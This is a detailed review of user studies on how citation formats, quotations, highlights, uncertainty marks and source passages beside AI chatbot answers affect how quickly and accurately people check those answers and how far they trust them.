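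The annotators first rated each whole answer for fluency and usefulness, without its citation markers. They then judged, one sentence at a time, whether the sources supported everything in the sentence. The sources appeared beside it with the cited passages highlighted. The time to verify is how long each judgment took. To adjust for reading speed, the researchers divided each time by that annotator's average for quoted sentences. No annotator checked the same question in two forms, so familiarity with the sources could not speed anyone up.

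### Faster checking, less useful answers

Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. They took about three times as long to check a sentence from GPT-4 with Vertex as to check a quoted one.

The table shows how long the answers were and how often their citations were inadequate. The percentages are calculated from the paper's sentence counts.

| Answer | Average words | Sentences without full support | Sentences with a citation but without full support |
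|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 10% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 15% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83% | 13% |

Paraphrasing barely changed the total share of sentences without full support, but it more than doubled the share in the last column. Those failures are harder to notice than a missing citation, because a reader has to read the source to discover that it supports only part of the sentence.

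Usefulness moved in the opposite direction, and the paper reports that it rose by over 200% from the snippets to GPT-4 with Vertex. The size of that increase is hard to interpret because an average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the researchers must have rescaled the ratings. The direction is still clear, and length and style explain it. Of the quoted answers that missed the top rating, 80% of those to medical questions were too long, and 72% of those to the third-grader questions were in an unsuitable style.

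Over half of the lower-rated answers to multi-source questions had a different fault. They gave the premises but left out the conclusion. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer used four quotations to show that one director was Argentine and the other British, but didn't say whether they came from the same country. Paraphrasing it didn't help, because a strict paraphrase can't add a conclusion. The entailed answer gave the conclusion at the start, with the word "No".

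An interface could fix this fault by putting a short generated conclusion above the quotations, though readers would then have one more sentence to check. The researchers similarly suggest quoting the claims that most need checking and writing the rest more freely, as journalists do.

### How much the timing result can bear

The support figures describe models from 2024 and shouldn't be read as a ranking of current systems. The timing result is more likely to hold for newer models, because it depends mostly on how people read. Whichever model wrote the answer, matching a sentence to identical words in a highlighted passage is easier than working out whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. A newer model that writes plainer paraphrases might reduce the difference in checking time, though.

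Reworded sentences still took longer to check when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences, so errors in the reworded sentences don't explain the gap. The number of citations can't fully explain it either. Gemini's cited sentences took longer to check than the quoted sentences, even though they had one citation each, fewer than the quoted sentences had on average.

The advantage is less certain for whole answers, partly because quoted answers had about 70% more words than entailed ones. Even so, annotators took about as long to check an entailed answer as a quoted one, or longer. These comparisons are noisier and include only answers in which every sentence had a citation.

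A more serious problem for interface design is that the researchers told the annotators, correctly, that all the quotations were exact, so the annotators could skip comparing the wording. Readers of an ordinary chatbot have no such assurance, and comparing every word would use up some of the time saved. The 40% is therefore a fair estimate for quotations guaranteed to be exact, but part of the saving may come from skipping the check that catches false ones.

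The study also doesn't separate the effect of quotation marks from the effect of exact wording, because the quoted sentences had both and the paraphrased sentences had neither. The exact wording may account for the whole difference in checking speed. To test this, the researchers would have needed a version with the copied words but no quotation marks.

The annotators were also paid to check every sentence, with the source already open. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time. Quicker checking might encourage such readers to check more often, but it saves no time for those who never check. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether citations help people detect hallucinations.

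### Exact quotations that mislead

One question in the study asked what happened to the fourth member of the pop group Destiny's Child. The quoted answer is a string of eight quotations from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson, beginning with "I never left Destiny's Child" and later including "I was dismissed from the group". Because the answer never names Roberson, it reads as if the chatbot had been in the group.

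All eight quotations in that answer are exact, so a string match would approve them. Readers are unlikely to be misled about who was in Destiny's Child, but a medical assistant might answer a question about a drug with "We have seen no serious side effects". A reader would need to know whether a regulator or the manufacturer said this, and neither the quotation marks nor the string match would show which. The researchers treat the Destiny's Child answer as an unusual case that their system handles badly. The remedy is to make the system name the speaker outside the quotation marks, but that attribution is generated text and also has to be verified.

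In another answer, about Indian law, the system quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The source was an exam question that asks students which of several statements, including this one, are correct. The quotation presents the statement as the website's own claim.

Quotations out of context were rare in this study. Annotators rejected 16 of the 1,466 citations in the quoted answers. The researchers reviewed all 16 and agreed with three of the rejections, each of which involved a quotation taken out of context. In seven of the others, the annotator had ignored the context, and the remaining six were simple mistakes. The annotators were trained and saw the passage highlighted, but they still rejected some sound quotations. The researchers reviewed only the rejected citations, so the number of bad quotations that annotators accepted is unknown.

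### An experiment that planted errors

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues planted errors when they tested SymGen, a system in which software copies values from a table into the model's text. They recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked them to check summaries of basketball games against the official statistics.

The researchers started with five summaries they had verified by hand. They made three false versions of each by pointing one placeholder at a different field whose value was within two of the original. In a practice example, the summary gives Stephen Curry 38 points when he scored 37. Anyone who hovered over the 38 would see that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

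Each participant judged four summaries, each with an even chance of being false. Two had marked values, and hovering over a value showed its origin and highlighted the matching cell in the table. The other two were plain text. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| | With marked values | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the judgement (out of 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
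| Ease of reaching it (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The marks cut checking time by about 20%, but participants were equally likely to find errors with or without them. This comparison is better controlled than the one between quotations and paraphrases, because the summaries were identical except for how they were displayed. The results suggest that a display can make checking faster and more pleasant without making it more accurate.

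Confidence also rose slightly while accuracy did not, which suggests slightly worse calibration. The experiment was too small to be conclusive. With 60 people, each display covered about 120 summaries, about 60 of them false, so a difference of ten percentage points in the miss rate could easily have gone undetected.

All the planted errors were inside the marked values, so the experiment couldn't test how well people check the unmarked text. MIT EECS describes that text as a useful signal because it shows people which phrases need extra attention. The opposite danger, that people concentrate on the marked numbers and skim the prose between them, also went untested. Checking numbers from a table also differs from checking quotations. Participants had to notice that a figure belonged to a different player or category, whereas someone checking a quotation may have to notice that one word has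 changed.

### Whether quotation marks make text more credible

Studies of how readers respond to quotations in news stories long predate chatbots, and their results conflict. In *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (1998), 48 people read three online stories with quotes and three without. They rated the stories with quotes as more credible and of higher quality than otherwise identical stories without them, but liked them no better. The stories without quotes also lacked sources, so the difference may be due mostly to the presence of a source rather than to the quotation marks.

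Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied several features of a news story, including whether a researcher's words appeared as a direct quotation. Each feature had little or no effect on credibility by itself, but their combined effect was noticeable.

Among the older experiments, Schmierbach's, with 698 participants, is the closest to a test of visual marking. It attributed quotations from various kinds of people to Twitter and added visual cues to emphasise that attribution. The effects on credibility and quality were minimal, even though the sample was large enough to detect fairly small ones, possibly because people reading the news pay little attention to such details. If so, a pale blue background in a chat window may also have less effect than intended. But the cues emphasised where a quotation came from, not whether anyone had checked its wording, and readers who know that chatbots invent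 quotations may have more reason to look for a sign that a quotation is real.

Quoting exact words may affect readers' memory, which credibility ratings don't measure. Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013), in *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations*, compared sentences such as "Joanne said: 'I went out for dinner last night'" with "Joanne said that she went out for dinner last night". Readers remembered the exact wording better after direct speech, but not the situation it described. Readers of a quoted answer might therefore be more likely to notice a changed word if they later open the source. Those who never open it could also remember a fabricated quotation more strongly. The experiments tested neither possibility.

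*The Verbatim Access Effect* concerns the difference between what a speaker says and implies. Participants received a remark about giving the first response that comes to mind, which implied that they were responding too slowly. Those who could see the exact words when questioned were less likely to agree that the speaker had said they were too slow. In a third experiment, one in three participants could not recall the remark and typically replaced it with what it had implied.

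Someone who reads that library visits rose "after the branch began opening on Sundays" could make the same substitution and remember that Sunday opening caused the rise. Keeping the sentence on the screen might prevent that. This argument for showing exact words holds only if the quotation is accurate, because a fabricated one would give the reader a record of something nobody said.

### The missing direct test

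No published experiment appears to have planted fabricated quotations in AI answers, varied how the quotations looked, and counted how many of them people accepted. Several experiments are similar to this in different ways.

Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested the effect of false attributions by showing 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages that either named BBC News as the source or named no source. Naming the BBC made the messages more credible. A fabricated quotation often relies on a source's reputation in the same way, by attributing invented words to a court or an expert. However, the messages did not come from an AI assistant, and the experiment varied whether a source was named, not how its words were marked.

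Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. This is the best evidence here that a mark can reassure readers without good reason. If quotation marks work like citation markers, fabricated quotations would also reassure people, but the study measured trust in whole answers and did not test quotations.

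Two experiments vary the evidence that people see. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) deliberately makes about 30% of the AI's answers wrong and varies the material people can use to judge them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a display that linked claims to evidence lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. A trust questionnaire alone would have made that display look more effective than it was, so a test of quotation marking has to record which quotations people accept as well as how they feel about them.

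SymGen's experiment would need the fewest changes to become a direct test. The researchers already knew which summaries were false, and they changed the display while keeping the text the same. They could replace the basketball figures with exact, altered and fabricated quotations, then compare plain quotation marks with a coloured block or a label that reports a software check. Participants should be able to open the source but not be told to, because people told to look for errors may catch false quotations they would normally miss.

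## Experiments on highlighting parts of an answer

Coloured highlights can make people faster at checking an AI's answer but worse at noticing when it is wrong. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found both effects in *HoT*, where they showed students the same answers with and without highlights. The colours linked phrases in each answer to facts in the question, so like quotation marks, they showed where the phrases came from. However, the experiment included no quotations from outside sources.

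### How the highlights get into the answer

HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought. A chain of thought is the step-by-step solution a model writes before its final answer. The researchers give the model eight worked examples, then a new question. The model repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes its solution with the same tags around the words that use those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so that a phrase in the answer has the same colour as the fact it uses. For the hand-made examples, the researchers counted a phrase as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it.

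The model places all the tags itself, and no software checks whether it has chosen the right facts or used them correctly. The highlights are therefore no more guaranteed to be accurate than a quote block that a model generates in a chat window.

### Faster checking, more missed errors

For the user study, the researchers took 120 highlighted answers, half of them wrong. Some were answers to arithmetic word problems and the others to questions about a short passage. They removed the tags to make a plain version of each answer with the same wording. They then randomly assigned 63 undergraduate and graduate students to see only highlighted or only plain answers. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside help.

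| | With highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | 45.17% | 27.79% |

Highlights cut checking time by about 24%, but the share of wrong answers that students accepted rose from 28% to 45%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the study, overall accuracy falls from 75.5% to 69.7%. Students with highlights were more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. They were also worse at telling the two apart, with acceptance rates for right and wrong answers that differed by 39 percentage points, compared with 51 without highlights.

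The standard deviation of students' scores was 20 to 30 points on each accuracy figure. If the two groups were about equal in size, highlights plausibly lowered accuracy on wrong answers by roughly 4 to 31 points, while their effect on correct answers could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 18. The evidence that highlights make errors harder to spot is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people recognise correct answers.

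The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student's judgement of the answer as "incorrect", because they assumed that someone who can't verify an answer in two minutes probably has little confidence in it. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. They would have received credit for catching wrong answers they hadn't finished checking, and lost credit on correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often students ran out of time.

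### When the trade is worth making

Taken at face value, the averages imply that highlighting raises accuracy by 5.66 points on correct answers and lowers it by 17.38 points on wrong ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, highlighting improves overall accuracy only when 5.66*p* is greater than 17.38(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 17.38 / (17.38 + 5.66), or about 75%.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that models are usually right more often than that. They combined the students' results with the models' actual accuracy on 17 sets of test questions and estimated that highlighting would raise people's overall accuracy by 3.33 points on average. It would lower accuracy by about 2 points on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models often got wrong.

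That estimate includes a benefit unrelated to the display. Asking a model to tag facts also makes it answer more accurately, and the researchers used the higher accuracy to calculate the result for highlighted answers. On one set of algebra problems, tagging raised a Gemini model's accuracy from 81% to 96%, and the estimate for people checking its answers rose by 5.8 points. With the model's accuracy held at 81%, the colours alone would account for only about 1.4 of those points. A developer could get the more accurate answers without the highlights by hiding the tags from the reader.

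Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. The table separates these two mistakes and uses the students' results to estimate how highlighting would change the number of each in 1,000 answers. The last column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer has to be than rejecting a correct one before highlighting does more harm than good, ignoring the time saved.

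| Share of answers that are correct | Extra correct answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted | Highlighting does net harm if a missed error is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34 | 70 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 42 | 43 | 1 |
| 90% | 51 | 17 | 3 |
| 99% | 56 | 2 | 32 |

Highlighting increases the number of missed errors whatever the share of correct answers, although the increase is small when errors are rare. It is probably worthwhile for someone looking up a recipe, but may not be for a lawyer checking a brief. Suppose the lawyer spends five minutes on needless research each time they wrongly doubt a correct answer. With 90% of 1,000 answers correct, highlighting would save about four hours of checking and another four of research, but the lawyer would miss 17 more errors. That saves about half an hour per extra missed error, which is too little when false quotations can lead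 to a fine. With 99% correct, the saving is about five hours per extra missed error, and the choice is less clear.

These figures apply only if people are as alert as the students were. Half of the answers the students saw were wrong, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one error in a hundred answers may check less carefully and could miss a larger share of errors, with or without highlights.

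### Accurate highlights around a wrong answer

Nguyen and colleagues give examples of wrong answers that students accepted. In one problem, students must find how much more money Arash needs for a music festival that costs 420, when he has 90 and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts, with every number accurate, and correctly worked out the club's share as 84. But it didn't subtract that share, so it answered 330 instead of 246.

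In another example, a passage about an American football game mentions three field goals by Garrett Hartley in the fourth quarter, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". A student who followed the colours back to the passage would have found both field goals there, and would have had to read the part that wasn't highlighted to catch the error.

SymGen's marked table values may not have raised the miss rate because the errors planted in that experiment were inside the marks. In the student study, the highlights led to true facts, and the mistakes were elsewhere. An exact quotation has the same weakness when the claim beside it goes beyond the quoted words, as most of Claude Opus 5's clinical claims did.

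The researchers warn about this risk in medicine, law and finance, and advise users to treat the highlights as "a tool for inspection, not as proof". Their results suggest that this advice may not be enough, because the students' only task was inspection.

### Marks that show doubt

An interface can instead highlight the text that is most likely to be wrong. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of highlighting in two experiments with 208 IBM employees in total. Participants first saw a plain answer next to its source, then the same answer with six different displays of how well it agreed with the source. One display coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. Others coloured only the doubtful parts, added numerical scores, or scored single terms instead of phrases.

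Participants liked the fully coloured phrases best. On a 7-point scale, this display raised trust in the AI system from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. It also made accuracy seem easier to judge in the first experiment (4.74, up from 4.29), but the smaller rise in the second was not statistically significant. Scores attached to single terms made accuracy seem harder to judge in the second experiment, where one answer had 39 marked terms.

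Trust rose even though about half of the first answer and about a third of the marked terms in the second experiment were wrong. The rise may be justified, because a system that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, and average trust stayed below the middle of the scale. The 30 participants who had thought the plain answer was accurate lowered their trust when they saw the colours, and the rest raised it. Do and colleagues take this as a sign of better calibration, but some of it may be chance, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

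The experiments can't show whether the colours help people find errors, because participants only gave ratings. The marks were also more reliable than a real system's would be. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they calculated them by comparing the answer with a correct version, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have.

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), an earlier paper on the same designs, also tested ways of linking an answer to its source. Colouring every phrase by its factuality raised trust. Linking the answer to its source with reference numbers or colour gradients also raised trust, but did not make accuracy easier to judge. Similarly, in the student study, links to true facts made people more accepting but no better at telling true from false.

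*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. When checking is easy and errors are serious, as with legal quotations, it is better to reject a correct answer than to rely on a wrong one.

### Hiding doubtful text

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested whether an interface should show doubtful text at all. In their study, 148 people each completed four question-answering tasks with the help of AI answers. The researchers compared five ways of presenting a sentence such as "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", in which the move is doubtful:

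- leave the sentence unmarked
- highlight the doubtful words in orange
- highlight the sound words in blue
- replace the doubtful words with "[..]"
- make them vaguer, as in "moving to another country in the 1950s"

Removing the doubtful words or making them vaguer led to more trust than the other three methods, and participants thought the answers were just as good. The extra trust was reasonable because the answers were more accurate. People had labelled the false statements by hand, and the researchers had corrected the vague versions. With a less reliable detector, the interface would delete some true statements and leave some false ones unmarked.

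Neither way of hiding text works well inside a quotation. Readers would take "[..]" for an ordinary ellipsis, and putting vaguer wording between quotation marks would alter the quotation. If an interface removed a false quotation entirely, readers wouldn't learn that the assistant had made one up, and knowing that helps them decide how far to trust the rest of the answer.

### Directing people to the right places

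Marking doubtful parts of an answer can also help people decide what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to imagine they were preparing background material for a teammate. Each person received two long AI answers and could make only five checks on each. In one answer, every sentence had a label showing low, medium or high support. For the other, participants used U-Lens, which highlights specific doubtful details, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check them.

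Participants took 22.32 minutes with U-Lens and 28.81 minutes with the labels. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 out of five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Their final judgements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant with so few participants.

Nearly all the checks with U-Lens concerned real errors, but more than a quarter of the judgements were wrong. Finding a suspicious detail is evidently easier than working out whether it is true. The second step is often simpler for a quotation, because the reader only has to compare the words with the source.

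Several participants noticed that they had neglected the text U-Lens left unmarked. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others said U-Lens had drawn their attention to details, such as a birthplace, that they would normally have assumed were correct. The experiment compared two ways of showing doubt and had no plain version, so it can't show whether people who see marks miss more errors in unmarked text than people who see no marks.

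A label on a whole answer gives readers much less information than highlighting parts of it. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants who saw a confidence label gave answers marked high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and answers marked low confidence 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, although both effects were small. The researchers found no evidence that the label had less effect when the answer was wrong.

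The same researchers interviewed eight people, who understood "confidence" in several ways. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so there was no need to check again.

### Coloured underlines on quotations

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing marks on quotations. They built an assistant that helps writers develop stories about climate change and supports its suggestions with quotations from 162 research documents. Software compares each quotation with the documents and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. The underlines show both which text is quoted and how doubtful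 each quotation is, based on matching words rather than the model's confidence.

Twenty-six professionals, including journalists and filmmakers, worked for 20 minutes with underlined quotations and 20 minutes with plain ones. Both versions had numbered citation markers. Trust was higher with the underlines (5.11 out of 7, compared with 4.58). Participants hovered over citations and underlined quotations an average of 21.35 times, compared with 3.46 times in the plain version.

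Most of that increase came from having more to hover over, since plain quotations didn't respond to the mouse. The underlines received 525 of the 555 hovers. The numbered markers received the rest, about one per person, which was fewer than in the plain version. The number of times people opened a source rose from 1.77 to 2.58, but the difference was not statistically significant. The colours seemed to direct attention. The 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline averaged 3.24 hovers per yellow or red underline and 0.86 per green one.

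The assistant produced 1,340 quotations, of which the software marked 84 yellow or red. The researchers checked these 84 by hand and found 79 wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 were misattributed and 6 were paraphrases. The warnings were right 94% of the time, much better than can be expected from a model's general confidence in an answer.

A green underline is less certain to mark an exact quotation. It requires a score of only 0.8, and the software can score partial matches anywhere from 0.4 to 1. A long quotation with one changed word might therefore be underlined in green, just as it might pass OpenNovelty's approximate matching. The researchers did not check the 1,256 green quotations, so it is unknown how many were altered.

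This study showed actual fabricated quotations in two different displays to people working to a deadline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which false quotations participants noticed, so the miss rate is unknown. The version with underlines also let people click a quotation to jump to its place in the source, which may have affected trust as much as the colours did. That version also included a 3D map of the documents, but only six people used it.

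### How far the student study applies to quotations

The students in the highlighting study judged whether an answer was right, not whether its words came from a source. None of the errors in the published examples was a false quotation. The study's 45% miss rate is therefore not an estimate of how many fabricated quotations people would miss.

Its highlights also differ from guaranteed quotations because the model chose what to highlight, and the colours gave students no software-verified information. If software controls the mark, a fabricated quotation can't receive it, so readers can rely on the mark for the wording. They could still be misled about whether the quotation supports the claim beside it.

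The students also had all the evidence on the same screen, in the question itself. A quotation usually comes from a document that the reader has to open, and few people do. If highlights led students to accept more wrong answers even with the evidence in front of them, readers who never see the source might accept wrong answers at least as readily, but they may also be more wary of a quotation they can't check. Showing the source passage beside the answer would put readers in a position more like the students'.

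## Experiments on showing source passages beside an answer

People who can read the relevant source passage next to an answer catch more errors than people who get a model's explanation instead. The clearest evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe*, in which Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) planted false answers and varied the material people could use to check them. The answers contained no quotations, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people miss false quotations.

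### Passages, full documents and explanations

The researchers used three articles about threatened animals from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. A model extracted five details from each article, such as the location of the study and the main finding. All of its answers were accurate, so the researchers also had it write plausible false ones, which they edited to match the true ones in format and detail. For an article about capercaillie, a large woodland grouse, the true location was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were false.

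The 162 participants, all in the United States, marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. A third had the whole article as a PDF, a third had three paragraphs from it, and a third had only an explanation written by a model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy of judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
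| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The last two error rates can be calculated from the rows above them if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Accuracy is then 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *m*) and acceptance is 0.7*a* + 0.3*m*, where *a* is the share of correct answers accepted and *m* is the miss rate, the share of wrong answers accepted. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy and solving for *m* gives *m* = 0.5 − (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6.

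Passages reduced the time taken by 28%, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. But the explanations did harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. People who read them accepted nearly every answer, which lowered their accuracy only slightly because most answers were correct. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those reading explanations would have been 95% accurate overall, compared with 84% for those reading passages, while still accepting 60% of the wrong answers.

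The passages worked well partly because the software chose them by searching the article for the words of the AI's answer. A search for "Alberta, Canada" in an article about Scotland, for example, would have returned three paragraphs that didn't mention Alberta. The same method can make people too suspicious of a correct answer, because a summary may draw on six paragraphs and a reader who sees only three of them can't confirm all of it. People with passages accepted fewer of the answers that listed or summarised several points than people with the whole article did.

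The 60% miss rate probably exaggerates the danger of explanations in general. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model that looked for faults might do less harm. Participants who saw the explanations trusted them about as much as other participants trusted the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other participants did.

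Irons and colleagues excluded data from people who seldom opened the supporting material, so the results describe readers who look at the evidence. Most chatbot users don't look at it, and the study can't show how many errors those users would miss.

An altered quotation might be easier to catch than a false summary when the source is shown beside it, because the reader only has to match words. It might also be harder, because some of the false answers here, such as Alberta instead of Scotland, were entirely wrong, while the library assistant's "We expect Sunday opening to continue" keeps most of the original sentence's words.

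### Evidence in the same window

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use evidence when it is close at hand. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The same window held two evidence documents, each in a box that opened with one click. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

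About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The 35.7% is roughly how often they missed an error, but a participant who chose to do more research may have felt unsure without having found one.

The researchers conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully. Their experiment can't establish this because every participant had the evidence. A group without it might have used about as many of the AI's wrong verdicts, or more.

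The experiment varied the explanation. One group read why the system had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and the percentage. Explanations did not significantly increase overreliance. People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when an explanation justified them, compared with 35.5% in the control group. With about 70 people in each group, a real difference of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

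This result can be reconciled with that of Irons and colleagues because the two experiments used explanations differently. In theirs, the explanation replaced the source, while here it quoted the evidence, and readers could open the document to check. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people spent building it. The explanation showed that this came from a misrepresented quotation, whose author had also written that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. Readers who doubted the explanation could find both parts of the quotation in the evidence.

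Explanations still reduced the amount of checking. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

The researchers removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones wouldn't sway participants, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge the sources, and took statistics as a sign of quality. A passage full of numbers may therefore reassure readers for the same poor reason that a citation does, even when the numbers are inconclusive.

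### Citations that show a calculation

A source display can also show where a number came from. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of what visitors do on a shopping website. When a user points at a number in its answer, a panel shows which visits the software counted and how it calculated the result.

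The researchers ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They saw the statements alone, with program code, or with the citation panel. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong.

| Average rating | Statement alone | With code | With citation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
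| First experiment, all statements correct | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones higher than the correct ones, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart. With the panel, the ratings for correct and wrong statements differed by nearly five points on a six-point range.

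The results of the second experiment can't be credited to the panel alone, because the interface also coloured each wrong figure red and highlighted the conflict in the panel. It never coloured a correct figure red, so participants could have reached the right ratings by following the colour without reading the calculation. The code group saw evidence without red marks and still rated wrong statements much lower than people with no evidence did. This suggests that evidence helps without a warning, at least when people can understand it. Sixteen of the 30 people in the code group had little or no coding experience.

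A panel without the red would be a harder test, because two of the errors came from a missing step. In one, the chatbot answered that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the calculation included every age group. A reader would have to notice that the panel didn't mention age. A reader would likewise have to notice an omission when a quotation has lost a condition, such as the library managers' "if the county renews its grant".

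In the first experiment, every statement was correct, and citations raised ratings. People who believe anything with a citation would have produced the same result, so only the second experiment shows whether the display helped participants tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

### Links and icons without the source text

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested clickable source links, which hide the source's text until the reader follows them. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They prepared all the answers in advance, which let them vary whether an answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had sources.

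Explanations made people more likely to rely on an answer whether it was right or wrong, which agrees with Irons and colleagues' result. Sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on correct ones, though they increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did. Both made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Measuring only confidence would therefore not have shown that sources helped people avoid errors and explanations didn't.

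Warren and colleagues report that participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. Credibility could explain why people relied more on correct answers, but not why they relied less on wrong ones, since a respected name should make a wrong answer more convincing. The minority who opened the links probably account for much of that fall. If 60 of 100 readers would have accepted a wrong answer, and a quarter of those 60 open a page that corrects it, up to 15 could change their minds. Seeing the links may also have prompted some people to think harder without opening them.

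The researchers in this experiment had checked that the sources contained correct information, so a reader who followed a link from a wrong answer could find the right one. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, included random citations. These still raised trust in the answer, although people who checked them trusted it less. The two results are compatible, because a link can reassure people who don't open it and correct some of those who do. Its net effect depends on the size of each group and on the linked page. The studies also measured different outcomes, reliance in the first and trust in the second.

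Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so something else about those three questions may also have lowered reliance.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues tested source icons, which give readers even less than a link. Some participants saw a screenshot of an answer with source icons underneath that they couldn't open. They trusted the chatbot slightly more than participants who saw a confidence percentage. The effect of the different indicators disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, as one would expect, since participants no longer needed a clue. The experiment shows that icons can influence a first impression, but it couldn't test whether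 sources help people check answers.

In interviews for the same research, people said they wanted to see excerpts. One person liked a design because it showed "exactly which part was taken from the source", while another said they probably wouldn't inspect a link if they were in a rush.

### Interfaces that join claims to excerpts

Some researchers have built displays that divide an answer into claims and attach evidence to each one. In *PaperTrail*, a model extracts claims from a set of research papers and from an assistant's answer, then matches the two lists. The reader sees which of the answer's claims have a match, along with supporting excerpts. The display also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, so the reader can see missing context that a check on wording can't reveal. For the library answer, this list could have included the sentence about school groups.

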